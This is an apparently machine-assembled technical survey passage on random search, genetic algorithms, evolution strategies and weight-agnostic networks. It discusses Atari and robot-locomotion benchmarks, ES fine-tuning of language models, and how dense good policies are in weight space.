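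The list of seeds also limits how much information selection can have supplied. Each seed only has to identify one of at most 1,000 children, which takes about ten bits. Selection therefore contributed at most about 1,700 bits over the roughly 170 generations of a one-billion-frame Frostbite run. The rest of the detail in the four million weights came from a random number generator unrelated to Frostbite, so a strong policy evidently doesn't need millions of carefully chosen weights.

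This gives a lower bound on the share of good policies. Suppose every network had 1,000 children for 170 generations, without selection. The last generation would contain 1,000^170 networks, or about 2^1,700, each with the same chance of being good. The GA repeatedly found good networks while visiting only a tiny part of this family tree, so the whole tree must contain at least about one on average. Good policies therefore make up at least about one in 2^1,700 of the networks that 170 random mutations can produce.

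That lower bound is far too low to show that good policies are common, and the true share could be anywhere above it. The length of the list depends only on the number of generations, so a GA that learned nothing in 170 generations would produce an equally long list. The list also leaves out whatever people contributed by choosing the architecture, screen-shrinking method and mutation size.

### Are good solutions "unexpectedly dense"?

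Such and colleagues concluded from the wins of random search that sampling densely around the origin is sometimes enough to find better policies than gradient-based methods do. They also concluded, from the success of the GA, that solutions of increasing quality are "unexpectedly dense" in parameter space.

The GA's later scores are weak evidence about the hit rate under the initial distribution, because mutation moves the networks far from their initial weights. Nearly all the weights lead into the 512 hidden units, which have about 8,000 inputs each, so these weights start with a standard deviation of about 0.011. Each mutation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.002. The combined effect of independent mutations grows with the square root of their number, so about 30 of them change a typical weight by as much as its initial standard deviation. A network at the end of a Frostbite run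 may have gone through 170 mutations. Its success is evidence that better policies tend to lie near good ones.

In random search, one good policy in several hundred thousand networks is far rarer than CartPole's 3%, but far more common than one would expect if each of the four million weights had to be right. A cluster of 720 processor cores can try that many networks in about an hour, so the result had practical interest.

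The GA did less well on other tasks in the same study. To make a simulated humanoid robot walk, it needed about 1,500 generations of 12,500 networks, or about 19 million in total. It took about 15 times longer than ES and still did slightly worse, even though the humanoid's network had only 167,000 weights, about 4% as many as the Atari network. In a maze seen from above, where the reward measured the straight-line distance to the goal, the GA got stuck in a dead end. It solved the maze with the same network when it selected for new behaviour instead of reward, so it had failed because of the reward, not because successful policies were out of its reach.

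### Weak opponents

Beating DQN, ES or A3C is not very impressive in some games, because these algorithms played them very poorly. In Kangaroo, A3C scored 94, below the 100 points that *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists for random joystick moves. In Enduro, A3C scored −82, while random moves earn 0. These low scores may be partly due to A3C's test episodes starting at positions taken from human games, as Such and colleagues acknowledge.

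On a scale where random moves score 0% and the human player scores 100%, random search reached 38% in Kangaroo and 27% in Frostbite, but only 9% in Gravitar, 5% in Enduro and 1% in Asteroids. The Frostbite policy with a median score of 3,170 reached 75%. In Atlantis and Assault, random search roughly matched the human, while DQN scored several times higher.

DQN's 797 was also below other Frostbite scores of its time. *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (2018) lists 2,930 for an improved version of DQN, 2,260 for a network evolved by the HyperNEAT method, and 8,144 for an evolved program. Testing conditions differed between these methods, but clearly an algorithm had learned Frostbite much better than DQN before random search was tried on the game.

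### Consistent exploration

Such and colleagues offer another explanation for their results, compatible with the first. DQN explores during training by occasionally taking a random action. A randomly drawn network keeps the same weights for the whole episode, so it acts more consistently, like the random networks in MountainCar. Such and colleagues call this temporally extended exploration.

In Frostbite, the random network built an igloo with a series of 17 actions. An agent that chose each action independently, with a one-in-three chance of getting it right, would complete the series about once in 129 million attempts. A network whose weights happen to make it jump down to the last row and then back up completes it every time.

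*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) provides indirect support. Its agent learns extended courses of action and can choose one as a single decision. Among agents that learn from a single stream of experience, it has the best results on ten especially hard Atari games. Its largest gains came in games where the player must explore for a long time before scoring, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

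Consistency can't be the whole explanation, since ES also plays each episode with fixed weights and scored only 370 in Frostbite. But to the extent that it is right, random search beat DQN because DQN explored poorly, so the win is less of a reason to call the estimated hit rates high. The estimates themselves don't depend on how DQN performed.

### Scoring without looking at the screen

The original Atari console had no source of randomness, so in the standard emulator the same sequence of actions always led to the same game. An agent could therefore score well by memorising moves. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) demonstrates this with the Brute, a program that follows the best sequence it has found so far and occasionally tries a change. In Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, about twice DQN's score.

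The same study then introduced "sticky actions", where the agent's previous action is repeated a quarter of the time in place of its new one. The Brute's Asterix score fell to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. Waiting a random number of steps at the start, as Such and colleagues did, is a weaker safeguard. It stops an agent from replaying one fixed sequence, but methods like the Brute still do well.

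Researchers who evolve networks had worried about this earlier. In *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014) gave some of their networks a repeatable pattern of random noise in place of the screen. These networks couldn't see the game, so anything they learned had to be a memorised sequence of moves.

Some successful policies hardly use the screen. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) analysed trained networks and found that the one for Freeway, a game about crossing a road, always pressed "up", while the one for Bowling repeated a fixed loop of actions. A program in *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* earned a high score in Centipede by holding the joystick down and to the left and firing continuously. The same method's Kung-Fu Master program mostly repeated a crouching punch and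 averaged 57,400, compared with 22,736 for a human.

Good policies could be common in some games because random networks often produce simple behaviours that score well. If a network's output depends only weakly on the image, it chooses the same action nearly every time. Suppose half of all random networks behave like this, and each of the 18 joystick actions is equally likely to be the one repeated. Then one random network in 36 would repeat the action that works in Centipede. A policy that always chooses the same action would also pass the test with sticky actions, because repeating its previous action doesn't change what it does.

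The Frostbite policy is more complicated than that, but it's unclear how much it responds to the screen. It coped with different waiting times, so it was not replaying one exact sequence. Such and colleagues did not test it with sticky actions. In *Accelerating Deep Neuroevolution on Distributed FPGAs for Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Asseman, Antoine and Ozcan (2020) found that networks the GA had trained with random waiting times failed when the game changed slightly, which is a reason to doubt that the Frostbite policy responds much to the screen.

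Asseman and colleagues therefore trained their own networks with sticky actions. After one billion frames, the GA averaged 6,225 in Frostbite, more than the 4,536 that Such and colleagues had reported without sticky actions. The GA can evidently find robust Frostbite policies. Asseman and colleagues did not repeat the random-search control, so their results don't show how many random networks would still score well with sticky actions.

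### What the architecture contributes

Such and colleagues sampled only convolutional networks, so their results apply only to that architecture. A convolutional layer applies the same filters across the whole screen, so even random filters respond the same way to an iceberg wherever it appears. This probably makes sensible behaviour more likely than in a network with a separate weight for every pixel and hidden unit. Testing this would require running the same random search on a network without convolutions.

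Some later evidence suggests that structure matters more than the number of weights. Asseman and colleagues removed the 512-unit layer, leaving 134,272 weights, about 3% of the original. Their GA scored higher on all 13 games after one billion frames. They also changed the numerical precision and how they chose the best network, so they caution that the smaller size may not be the cause.

Garbus and Pollack (2025), in *Low Rank Factorizations are Indirect Encodings for Deep Neuroevolution*, changed the distribution of the weights more directly. They built each large table of weights by multiplying two much smaller tables, so one mutation changes many weights in a coordinated way. This left only 26,674 numbers to evolve for a network with 902,066 weights. In ten trials on Frostbite, this version did better than a GA that mutated all the weights separately. It also beat a GA with a small ordinary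 network of 17,350 weights, so having fewer numbers to search cannot explain the advantage.

In Kangaroo, three of the ten structured trials reached 7,000 or more, while the best of the 20 ordinary trials reached 4,400. The results varied so much between trials that the overall difference was not statistically significant. In Gravitar the methods performed about equally.

The effect was clearest in a small language model that Garbus and Pollack evolved to predict the next word of children's stories. The first generation of structured networks, before any selection, performed as well as small ordinary networks did after hundreds of generations. The large structured and ordinary networks had the same layers and number of weights, but the share of good settings differed because their weights came from different distributions.

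### Atari since 2017

The GA results held up when Asseman and colleagues tested a larger set of 59 games. With 200 million frames per game, the GA beat DQN on 30. It never scored in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are far apart. In Pitfall and Tennis, early attempts to play lose points, so the GA settled on policies that avoid playing and score zero. The GA was still losing at Pong after six billion frames, though DQN wins that game easily.

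Evolution is still a minority approach. *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025) describes evolution strategies as struggling with large inputs like images, and compresses the screen before evolving a policy. The method in *Surrogate-Assisted Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning Based on Autoencoder and Hyperbolic Neural Network* (2025) averaged 1,894 points in Alien after 100 million frames. PPO, a common gradient-based method, averaged 633 after 40 million frames, and a human averaged 7,190.

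Gradient-based agents now outscore both random search and the simple GA on most games. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports scores for DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of the game and trains inside it. After 10 million frames, it scored 470 in Amidar, 3,518 in Assault and 7,319 in Asterix. The GA of Such and colleagues scored 377, 814 and 2,255 in these games after 600 times as many frames. In Asteroids, however, DreamerV3 scored 1,359, barely more than random search's 1,307 and about half the GA's 2,700, though it trained on far fewer frames.

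With longer training, the best agents greatly exceed ordinary human players. In *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025), the strongest agent's median score across 56 games was about four times the human reference. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that reference comes from people who had played for only about two hours, and even the best agents fall well short of human world records. General-purpose AI models that can read images still trail specialised agents. In *AtariBench* (2026), agents trained on a single game came first in 14 of 16 games.

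## Random search that estimates a gradient

The best-known result under the name "random search" is in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018), which trained simulated robots to walk. The method starts from a single setting of the weights, tries small random changes, and uses the returns to work out which way to move. It is therefore an adaptive random search rather than guessing and, because it averages over the changes it tries, a close relative of evolution strategies (ES).

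### How random changes reveal a slope

Mania and colleagues started from an old procedure that they call basic random search. Every weight begins at zero, and the procedure repeats four steps:

1. Draw N random directions δ₁, …, δ_N. Each is a list of standard normal numbers, one per weight.
2. For each direction, run one episode with the weights w + νδ and one with w − νδ, where ν is a small number.
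3. Subtract the second return from the first.
4. Multiply each direction by its difference, average the results, and move the weights by α times this average.

As a formula, with r for the return of one episode, the update is

w ← w + (α/N) Σₖ [r(w + νδₖ) − r(w − νδₖ)] δₖ.

On average, the update points along the gradient, although the method never calculates a derivative. Let g be the gradient, the list of slopes of the return with respect to each weight. Over a short distance the return is nearly linear, so the difference in step 3 is about 2ν(g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …), where the subscripts now number the weights. Step 4 multiplies this by δ, which for the first weight gives 2ν(g₁δ₁² + g₂δ₂δ₁ + …). Because δ₁² averages one and products such as δ₂δ₁ average zero, the average is 2νg₁. The same holds for every other weight.

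When ν is larger, the return may not be close to linear, but the update still follows the gradient of a blurred return, which is the average return of policies scattered around w with standard deviation ν. Blurring turns sudden jumps into slopes, so the method can handle returns that change in steps.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, had already used the same idea to train neural networks. They also tested each random change together with its opposite, and they replaced the returns with ranks so that a few extreme scores would not dominate. Their version was easy to spread over many processors, because processors that share their random seeds can reconstruct each other's changes and only need to exchange the returns. With 1,440 processors, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in ten minutes.

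ES learns nothing if all the perturbed networks behave alike. Salimans and colleagues found that in some Atari games, randomly perturbed networks often took the same action whatever was on the screen. They fixed this with virtual batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using statistics from a fixed set of screens. The networks then reacted to much smaller differences between images, and their actions varied enough to earn occasional rewards. The change made random weights less likely to produce a policy that always presses one button.

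### Augmented Random Search

Basic random search did poorly on the harder walking tasks, so Mania and colleagues made three changes and named the result Augmented Random Search (ARS).

They divided each step by σ_R, the standard deviation of the returns used to compute it. Once the humanoid can walk, a small change to its policy's weights may make it fall early, so the returns vary far more than at the start of training. Without this scaling, the steps at iteration 300 would be about a thousand times larger than the first ones.

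They also normalised each of the robot's measurements by subtracting its running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation. Without normalisation, the same change in weight affects the robot's actions much more through a measurement that ranges from 90 to 100 than through one that ranges from −1 to 1. Normalisation makes these effects more similar, and has the same effect as making larger random changes to the weights on measurements that vary little.

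Finally, they used only the most promising directions. ARS ranks each direction by the better of its two returns and averages over the top b. The full update is

w ← w + α/(bσ_R) Σₖ [r(w + νδₖ) − r(w − νδₖ)] δₖ,

where the sum now runs over those b directions.

### Linear policies for walking robots

The test tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each robot has to move forward, and its policy sets the force at every joint. Rajeswaran and colleagues showed in 2017 that linear policies could do these tasks when trained with natural policy gradients. That method varies the robot's actions and estimates a gradient from the results. Salimans and colleagues showed that random changes to the weights could train neural networks for the same tasks. Mania and colleagues combined the two ideas by using random changes to the weights to train linear policies. Their policies multiply the measurements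 by a table of weights and have no hidden units.

The table gives the average number of episodes needed to reach a set return. TRPO is a widely used policy gradient method, used here with a neural network. Each ARS figure is an average over three runs with the settings that worked best for that task.

| Task | Return to reach | ARS without normalisation or ranking | Full ARS | Natural gradient, linear policy | TRPO, neural network |
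|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 100 | 427 | 1,450 | not reached |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 89,493 | 1,973 | 13,920 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,430 | 10,240 | 1,707 | 11,250 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 392,000 | 24,000 | 36,840 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 3,580 | 101,066 | 20,800 | 39,240 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 6,000 | not reached | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

Full ARS needed the fewest episodes on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. Its best Humanoid policy averaged 11,600, which Mania and colleagues call far above any other result they had found. ARS did less well in some other comparisons. On HalfCheetah, for example, it reached 5,024 after ten million simulator steps, while soft actor-critic, a method that trains neural networks by gradient descent, reached about 11,500.

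Three runs are too few to show how reliable a method is, so Mania and colleagues repeated each task with 100 random seeds. About 70% of the runs succeeded on each task except Walker2d, where only 20% did. Every run started with all weights at zero, so the differences in outcome came from the random search directions and the randomness of the simulator. Some unsuccessful runs were only slow, while others settled on a poor way of moving that no small change improved. The humanoid sometimes learned to hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirl.

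### Standing still as a local optimum

The standard Humanoid reward includes a bonus of 5 points for every step the robot stays upright. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a robot that stands still earns almost 5,000 points, and one that topples forward at the end earns slightly more. Earlier researchers had counted Humanoid as solved at 2,500 or 5,280 points. Mania and colleagues considered these thresholds meaningless as tests of walking and used 6,000, as Salimans and colleagues had.

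The bonus also left ARS stuck on policies that stood still for all 1,000 steps, because a robot has to risk falling to learn to walk, and a fall ends the bonus. Mania and colleagues therefore subtracted the bonus during training and restored it when they measured the final policies.

This fix did not change the hit rate, because the final test stayed the same. But whether ARS found a walking policy or got stuck at a standing one depended on the reward that guided the search.

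### How researchers regard these benchmarks

The high scores of linear policies suggest that the walking tasks are easier than researchers had assumed, and a poor test of whether an algorithm can train large networks. Mania and colleagues also object that nobody knows the highest possible return on these tasks, that the field may have fitted its methods to a handful of robots, and that an algorithm can do well by exploiting quirks of the simulator. They also point out that published episode counts, including their own, leave out the episodes researchers used to choose settings.

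"Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning" also proposes the linear quadratic regulator, a classical control problem, as a test because its best solution is known. ARS found nearly optimal controllers for a difficult version of this problem, but a method that first estimated how the system behaves and then calculated a controller needed orders of magnitude less data.

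Later work on ES has used a wider range of tasks. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of ES on 16 tasks from five other collections. The researchers tuned the settings separately for each task and then ran ten seeds.

### Why half of all small steps help

The success of ARS shows that good linear policies exist and that a search starting at zero can often reach them. As with any adaptive method, success does not show that good policies are common.

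On a smooth landscape, small random steps often help, however rare good policies are. Wherever the gradient is not zero, the return is nearly linear close to the current weights, so if a step δ raises the return, −δ lowers it by about the same amount. The two steps are equally likely, so about half of all small steps raise the return.

An example with 100 weights shows that this has little to do with the hit rate. Let the return be minus the squared distance between the weights and a target, and call a policy good if its weights are within a distance of 1 from the target. If we draw the weights from a standard normal distribution, the probability of a good policy is less than one in 10⁷⁹, wherever the target is. That is a difficulty of at least 264 bits, compared with five bits for CartPole. Suppose a search is at a distance of 10 from the target. The next table gives the chance that one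 step in a random direction brings it closer.

| Length of the step | Chance that it helps |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.6% |
| 10 | about 1 in 20 million |

A search that keeps every helpful step and shortens its steps as it gets closer would need on the order of a thousand tries to find a good policy, while guessing would never find one.

Real returns are less smooth than this, and can have plateaus or local optima such as the standing humanoid. The success of ARS suggests that climbing the blurred return from zero weights usually leads to policies that walk.

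A search can learn from steps that make things worse, so the last row of the table does not rule out searches that take long steps. In this example, the difference between the returns at w + δ and w − δ is exactly four times the sum of the products δᵢ(tᵢ − wᵢ), where t is the target. The step's length does not appear separately because it lowers both returns equally. The difference therefore shows which of the two steps points toward the target, even when both lead to points much worse than w.

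### Language models that improve through worse copies

Something similar happens in language models with billions of weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to fine-tune such models, or train them further for a particular task. Their main task was Countdown, where the model combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. At each step they made 30 copies of the model, added Gaussian noise to every weight of each copy, and scored the copies on a set of problems. They then shifted the original model's weights by the average of the 30 noise vectors, weighting each vector by how far its copy's score was above or below the mean. The copies always chose their most likely next word, so any difference in score came from the weights.

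ES raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-weight Qwen model from 31.2% to 66.8%. The gradient-based methods PPO and GRPO reached at most 55.1% with the same number of scored answers and with settings tuned for each model. ES raised a Qwen model with half a billion weights from 0.1% to 14.4%, while the other methods reached at most 0.5%. Averaged over seven models, the gain was 36.4 percentage points for ES, about 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO.

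Qiu and colleagues called it counterintuitive that 30 copies could guide a search over billions of weights, and did not settle why this works. One natural explanation is that good changes are so common near a pretrained model that a sample of 30 nearly always includes some.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that ES does not depend on this. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles for 500 steps, again with 30 copies per step, and counted how many copies scored higher than the parent model they came from. At the start, a substantial share did. Partway through training, the share fell to zero or close to it, but the parent kept improving. The same happened with another language model, OLMo 2, and with a 60,000-weight image classifier that started from random values.

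To find out why the copies were worse, Dailey and colleagues took models from several points in training and made 300 noisy copies at each of several noise sizes. For copies of the original model, more noise made the scores vary more but hardly changed their average. After 100 steps of training, more noise clearly lowered the average. After 500 steps on Sudoku, copies made with the noise size used in training scored several standard deviations below the model they were copied from.

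The parent improves during training, so a copy that is worse than its parent late in training may still be better than the original model. The result was clearest when every copy answered the same 800 problems. With smaller batches, some copies beat the parent by luck.

Even so, this is the strongest evidence that adaptive search can succeed with a very low hit rate. The small-steps argument is that about half of all tiny changes help if the landscape is smooth. In these runs, ES made progress even though almost none of the changes it tried were improvements.

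### Signal and noise in one update

Dailey and colleagues explain the paradox by splitting each noise vector into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it, which they call noise. With d weights, the part along the gradient is a single standard normal number u, while the other part has a typical length of √(d − 1).

Suppose first that the score is exactly linear in the weights. A copy's score, measured in standard deviations from the mean, is then simply u. The update multiplies each noise vector by this number, so its part along the gradient becomes u², which averages one. The parts at right angles point in unrelated directions and partly cancel when averaged over N copies. With a step size of α, the update therefore has

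- signal: α
- noise: α√((d − 1)/N).

With seven billion weights and 30 copies, the noise is about 15,000 times as large as the signal, so almost all of each update moves the weights in directions unrelated to the task.

The parent can still improve because this movement lowers its performance only slightly. Near a good model the landscape curves downwards, so performance falls with the square of the distance moved. With the settings that Dailey and colleagues used, each copy is about 84 units from its parent, while the averaged update moves the parent about 7.6 units. According to their model of the landscape, curvature therefore lowers performance only about 1/120 as much for an update as for a typical copy. The update can improve the parent even when every copy is worse, because it is much shorter and has a consistent component along the gradient.

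The copies' scores also have to be informative at that distance. In a space with billions of dimensions, random noise vectors have almost exactly the same length, so curvature lowers every score by a similar amount. Subtracting the mean score removes this shared loss. Dailey and colleagues checked whether the remaining differences were meaningful by scoring the same 300 directions at several distances. Directions that did relatively well at a large distance usually did relatively well at a small one too, although the correlation weakened as the gap between the two distances grew.

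Smaller noise would avoid the paradox, but it made training slower. Dailey and colleagues tried a tenth and a quarter of the usual size. More copies beat their parent, yet the model improved much less. The reason is that accuracy is jagged at very small scales, because a tiny change in the weights can flip the answer to a single problem. This adds random variation of some size s to every score. If G is the length of the gradient and σ the size of the noise added to each weight, the expected signal becomes

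α · σG / √(σ²G² + s²).

When σG equals s, the signal is 71% of α. Reducing σ to a tenth of that value cuts the signal to 10% of α. Very large noise also fails, because differences in curvature then mask the slope. The best noise size lies in between, and at that size every copy can easily be worse than the parent.

### Following only the best copy

Dailey and colleagues compared ordinary ES on Sudoku, which averages all 30 copies, with a version that follows only the best copy. At each step, this version took the highest-scoring copy's noise vector, shrank it to the length of a normal ES update, and added it to the parent. The model improved, even though the chosen copy, with its noise at full size, was usually worse than the parent. But it improved clearly less than with ordinary ES. If ES worked by finding good candidates, the two versions should have worked about equally well.

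The linear model predicts a gap of this kind. The largest of 30 standard normal numbers is about 2.04 on average, so the best copy's noise vector goes about twice as far along the gradient as a typical one. Multiplying it by α/√30 shrinks it to the length of an ES update and leaves a signal of 0.37α. The average over all 30 copies has a signal of α at the same length, about 2.7 times as much. Low-scoring copies are useful too, because the update can move away from their noise directions.

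Dailey and colleagues call their finding a new paradigm in optimisation, which seems too strong. They credit earlier researchers with the trade-off between jaggedness and curvature, and a slope can be estimated from two test points even when neither is better than the point between them. Their new contribution is to show that a large model can improve this way for hundreds of steps. This corrects a common intuition about ES, expressed by Salimans and colleagues, that random changes must occasionally lead to better returns.

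### How many random changes a step needs

The population size in ES, the number of perturbed copies per step, determines how well the noise in the gradient estimate averages out. Unlike the number of tries in pure guessing, it is not directly related to the hit rate.

Finite-difference methods should generally need more steps as the number of weights grows. Salimans and colleagues answer this worry with the example of a linear model that receives every input twice. This doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder, because the difficulty depends on how many directions in parameter space affect the result.

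*The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to language models. It proposes that a few strongly curved directions account for most of the improvement in fine-tuning. Gan and Isola draw on this idea to explain why random changes near pretrained weights often help. The idea also fits the analysis by Dailey and colleagues, in which an update's random movement reduces its gain by an amount proportional to the total curvature divided by the number of copies, N. If most directions are nearly flat, this reduction is small and a few copies are enough. When Dailey and colleagues tested single updates on Sudoku, the gain rose with the number of copies and levelled off at around 30.

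Even 30 may be more than necessary. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen models of three sizes on school mathematics and on sorting questions by type, using only two pairs of opposite changes per step. When they standardised the score differences, as Qiu and colleagues do with the scores themselves, accuracy collapsed in all six combinations of model and task. When they used the raw differences, accuracy improved in five combinations and stayed roughly the same in the sixth, the smallest model on mathematics.

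Standardising fails here because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns any two different numbers into +1 and −1. A lead of one correct answer then moves the model as far as a lead of ten. Raw differences shrink when there is little to learn, which makes the steps smaller too. Two pairs can also both tie, leaving nothing to learn from, but Cho and Han estimate that this happens in only about 4% of steps for the middle-sized model with 16 problems per batch. The earlier failures with tiny populations therefore came at least partly from how the scores were processed.

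Training from scratch has so far required much larger populations. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small recurrent language model from random weights to predict text one character at a time. They varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576 and kept the amount of text per step fixed. A population of 2 did much worse than larger ones. The largest reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of similar dimensions trained by ordinary gradient descent, but it used about 180 times as much computing time.

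To make such populations practical, Sarkar and colleagues built each random change by multiplying two small matrices, much as Garbus and Pollack built the weights of their Atari networks. Each change is limited to a small set of directions, but the average over the population is not. In their 16 reinforcement learning tasks, the networks also started from random weights. Their version of ES matched ordinary ES on seven tasks, beat it on seven and did worse on two.

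Pretraining is probably one reason why 30 copies are enough for fine-tuning, since a pretrained model already has most of the abilities the task requires. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the model trained from scratch also had a different architecture, used integer weights, and had to learn to predict text in general, which is a much broader task than solving Sudoku. Training from random weights does not always require a large population either. The handwritten-digit classifier that Dailey and colleagues trained from scratch needed only 16 copies per step.

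## Networks that work with one random shared weight

The searches described so far change a network's weights and keep its wiring fixed. In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) instead searched for wirings that perform a task over a wide range of values for a single weight shared by all connections. One of their networks swings up a pole with a shared weight picked at random between −2 and 2. It usually fails when each connection gets its own random weight, so its success does not show that good policies fill much of its parameter space.

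### Searching for a wiring

Gaier and Ha adapted NEAT, a method from 2002 that evolves a network's weights and wiring together, and kept only the changes to the wiring. The search can give each hidden unit one of ten activation functions, including tanh, ReLU, sine, a step, a bell-shaped Gaussian curve and an inverter that flips the sign. For the swing-up task, the search works as follows:

1. Create 192 minimal networks. They have no hidden units, and only half of the possible connections between inputs and output.
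2. Run each network with all its weights set to −2, then to −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2.
3. Record the mean return over the six values, the return at the best value, and the number of connections.
4. Rank the networks. In 80% of cases the ranking uses the mean return and the number of connections, and in the other 20% it uses the mean and best returns. A network beats another if it is better on one of the two measures and no worse on the other.
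5. Pick eight networks at random and make the highest-ranked one a parent. Repeat this until there are enough parents for a new population.
6. Mutate the copies. A mutation changes the activation function of a hidden unit (50% of the time), splits a connection in two by inserting a new hidden unit (25%), or connects two units that were not connected before (25%).
7. Repeat from step 2 for 1,024 generations.

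Counting connections favours simple networks, but some useful structures need several new connections before they improve the return. Ignoring the number of connections in 20% of cases gives these structures a chance to develop.

The networks work with different shared weights because the search selected for this. When Gaier and Ha used a single value such as 0.7 throughout the search, the search was faster and the final score was higher, but the network failed completely at 0.6. Networks selected over six values also worked at values between and outside those six.

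### How the swing-up network balances a pole

Swing-up is a harder version of CartPole that no linear controller can solve. The pole starts hanging down, and the cart has to swing it upright and keep it there without leaving the track.

By generation 32, the search had found two mechanisms that work against each other. The first keeps the cart near the centre of the track. Positions left of centre are negative and positions right of centre are positive, so inverters attached to the position push the cart back towards the middle.

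The other mechanism is a Gaussian unit that takes the pole's angular speed as input. Its output is 1 when the pole is still and falls towards zero when the pole swings quickly in either direction. At the start the pole is still, so this unit drives the cart towards one edge. The inverters push back harder as the edge gets closer, slowing the cart. This makes the pole swing, which weakens the Gaussian signal. The cart then snaps back towards the centre and throws the pole upwards. If the pole falls, the cycle starts again.

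By generation 128, the networks had extra connections that let them keep the pole up long enough to balance it. When the shared weight changes, they balance the pole less reliably than they swing it up, but a network that drops the pole can try again.

A simple example shows why the shared weight's value matters so little. Suppose one connection carries the cart's position x to an inverter, and a second carries the inverter's output to the network's output. With a shared weight w, the force is −w²x. Since w² is positive for any nonzero w, the force always points towards the centre, and w only affects its strength. If the two connections have independent weights, the force is −w₁w₂x. Half the time w₁ and w₂ have opposite signs, and the network pushes the cart off the track. Gaier and Ha likewise concluded that the weights must be consistent, especially in sign, and that their size is not critical.

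### Shared and independent weights compared

Gaier and Ha also tested a two-legged robot that walks over rough ground and a car that drives around a random track. They ran the search nine times per task and analysed the best network. The table compares the wirings found by search with fixed, hand-designed ones from earlier work. Random weights lie between −2 and 2, and each score is an average over 100 trials.

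| Task | Wiring | Independent random weights | Random shared weight | Best shared weight | Individually trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing-up | Searched | 57 ± 121 | 515 ± 58 | 723 ± 16 | 932 ± 6 |
| Swing-up | Fixed | 21 ± 43 | 7 ± 2 | 8 ± 1 | 918 ± 7 |
| Biped | Searched | −46 ± 54 | 51 ± 108 | 261 ± 58 | 332 ± 1 |
| Biped | Fixed | −129 ± 28 | −107 ± 12 | −35 ± 23 | 347 ± 1 |
| Car racing | Searched | −69 ± 31 | 375 ± 177 | 608 ± 161 | 893 ± 74 |
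| Car racing | Fixed | −82 ± 13 | −85 ± 27 | −37 ± 36 | 906 ± 21 |

The comparison between 515 and 57 on swing-up is the most informative about volume. Both cases use the same wiring and range of weights, and differ only in whether the connections share one random weight or each have their own.

If ±121 is the standard deviation over the 100 trials with independent weights, then at most six trials reached 515 and at most three reached 723. This follows from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution. It is possible that no trial reached either score. So even for a wiring that a long search had adapted to the task, probably at most a few percent of independent weight draws do well.

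With independent weights, the searched wirings beat the fixed ones on all three tasks by more than chance would explain, but the gains were small compared with those from sharing the weight.

The walking and driving networks depend more on the shared weight's value. The biped averages 51 with a random value and 261 with its best value. A score of 300 usually counts as solving the task. The interactive version of *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* shows the robot balancing instead of walking at a bad value, 1.14.

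The fixed wirings were bound to fail with a shared weight. In a fully connected layer where all weights are equal, every unit receives the same sum and gives the same output. The network can then respond only to the sum of its inputs, and the biped's four joints all get the same command. The low scores in those columns therefore show that sharing one weight severely limits ordinary networks, not that ordinary wirings contain fewer good policies.

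### The bug that led to shared weights

Gaier and Ha first tried to evolve wirings that work with independent random weights, but had little success. At one point the method seemed to balance poles and make robots walk, but they then found that a bug in their code had given every connection the same random weight. They developed the shared-weight method while trying to understand why this worked.

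Their failed attempts are some evidence that wirings with a high hit rate under independent weights are rare, or at least hard to reach by small mutations. But the search may also have failed because the scores were too noisy to guide it. The error of an average over random draws depends on how much the scores vary, not on how many weights there are, so the number of dimensions is not an obstacle by itself, although Gaier and Ha say it makes reliable sampling infeasible for all but the simplest networks. With a standard deviation of 121, an average over six runs has a standard error of about 49, so selection could easily favor a wiring that averages 21 over one that averages 57. A single shared weight removes most of this noise, because every network can be run at the same six values.

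### A line through weight space

The best swing-up network has 52 connections, so each setting of its weights is a point in a 52-dimensional space. The settings where all the weights are equal form a straight line through the origin. A line has no volume in 52 dimensions, so independent draws from a normal distribution land on it with probability zero. Even if every point on the line gave a perfect policy, the hit rate could be zero.

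Moving along this line changes only the overall scale of the weights, and in the linear CartPole network only their direction mattered. Gaier and Ha fixed one direction in advance, in which all weights are equal, and searched for a wiring that suited it. We can't infer anything about how many other directions work from a network's tolerance along that one.

The good policies probably extend some distance from the line where all weights are equal. In a limited test on swing-up, Gaier and Ha added Gaussian noise to the shared value so that every weight was slightly different. The noise made no large difference unless it was very strong. They did not measure how wide the good region is.

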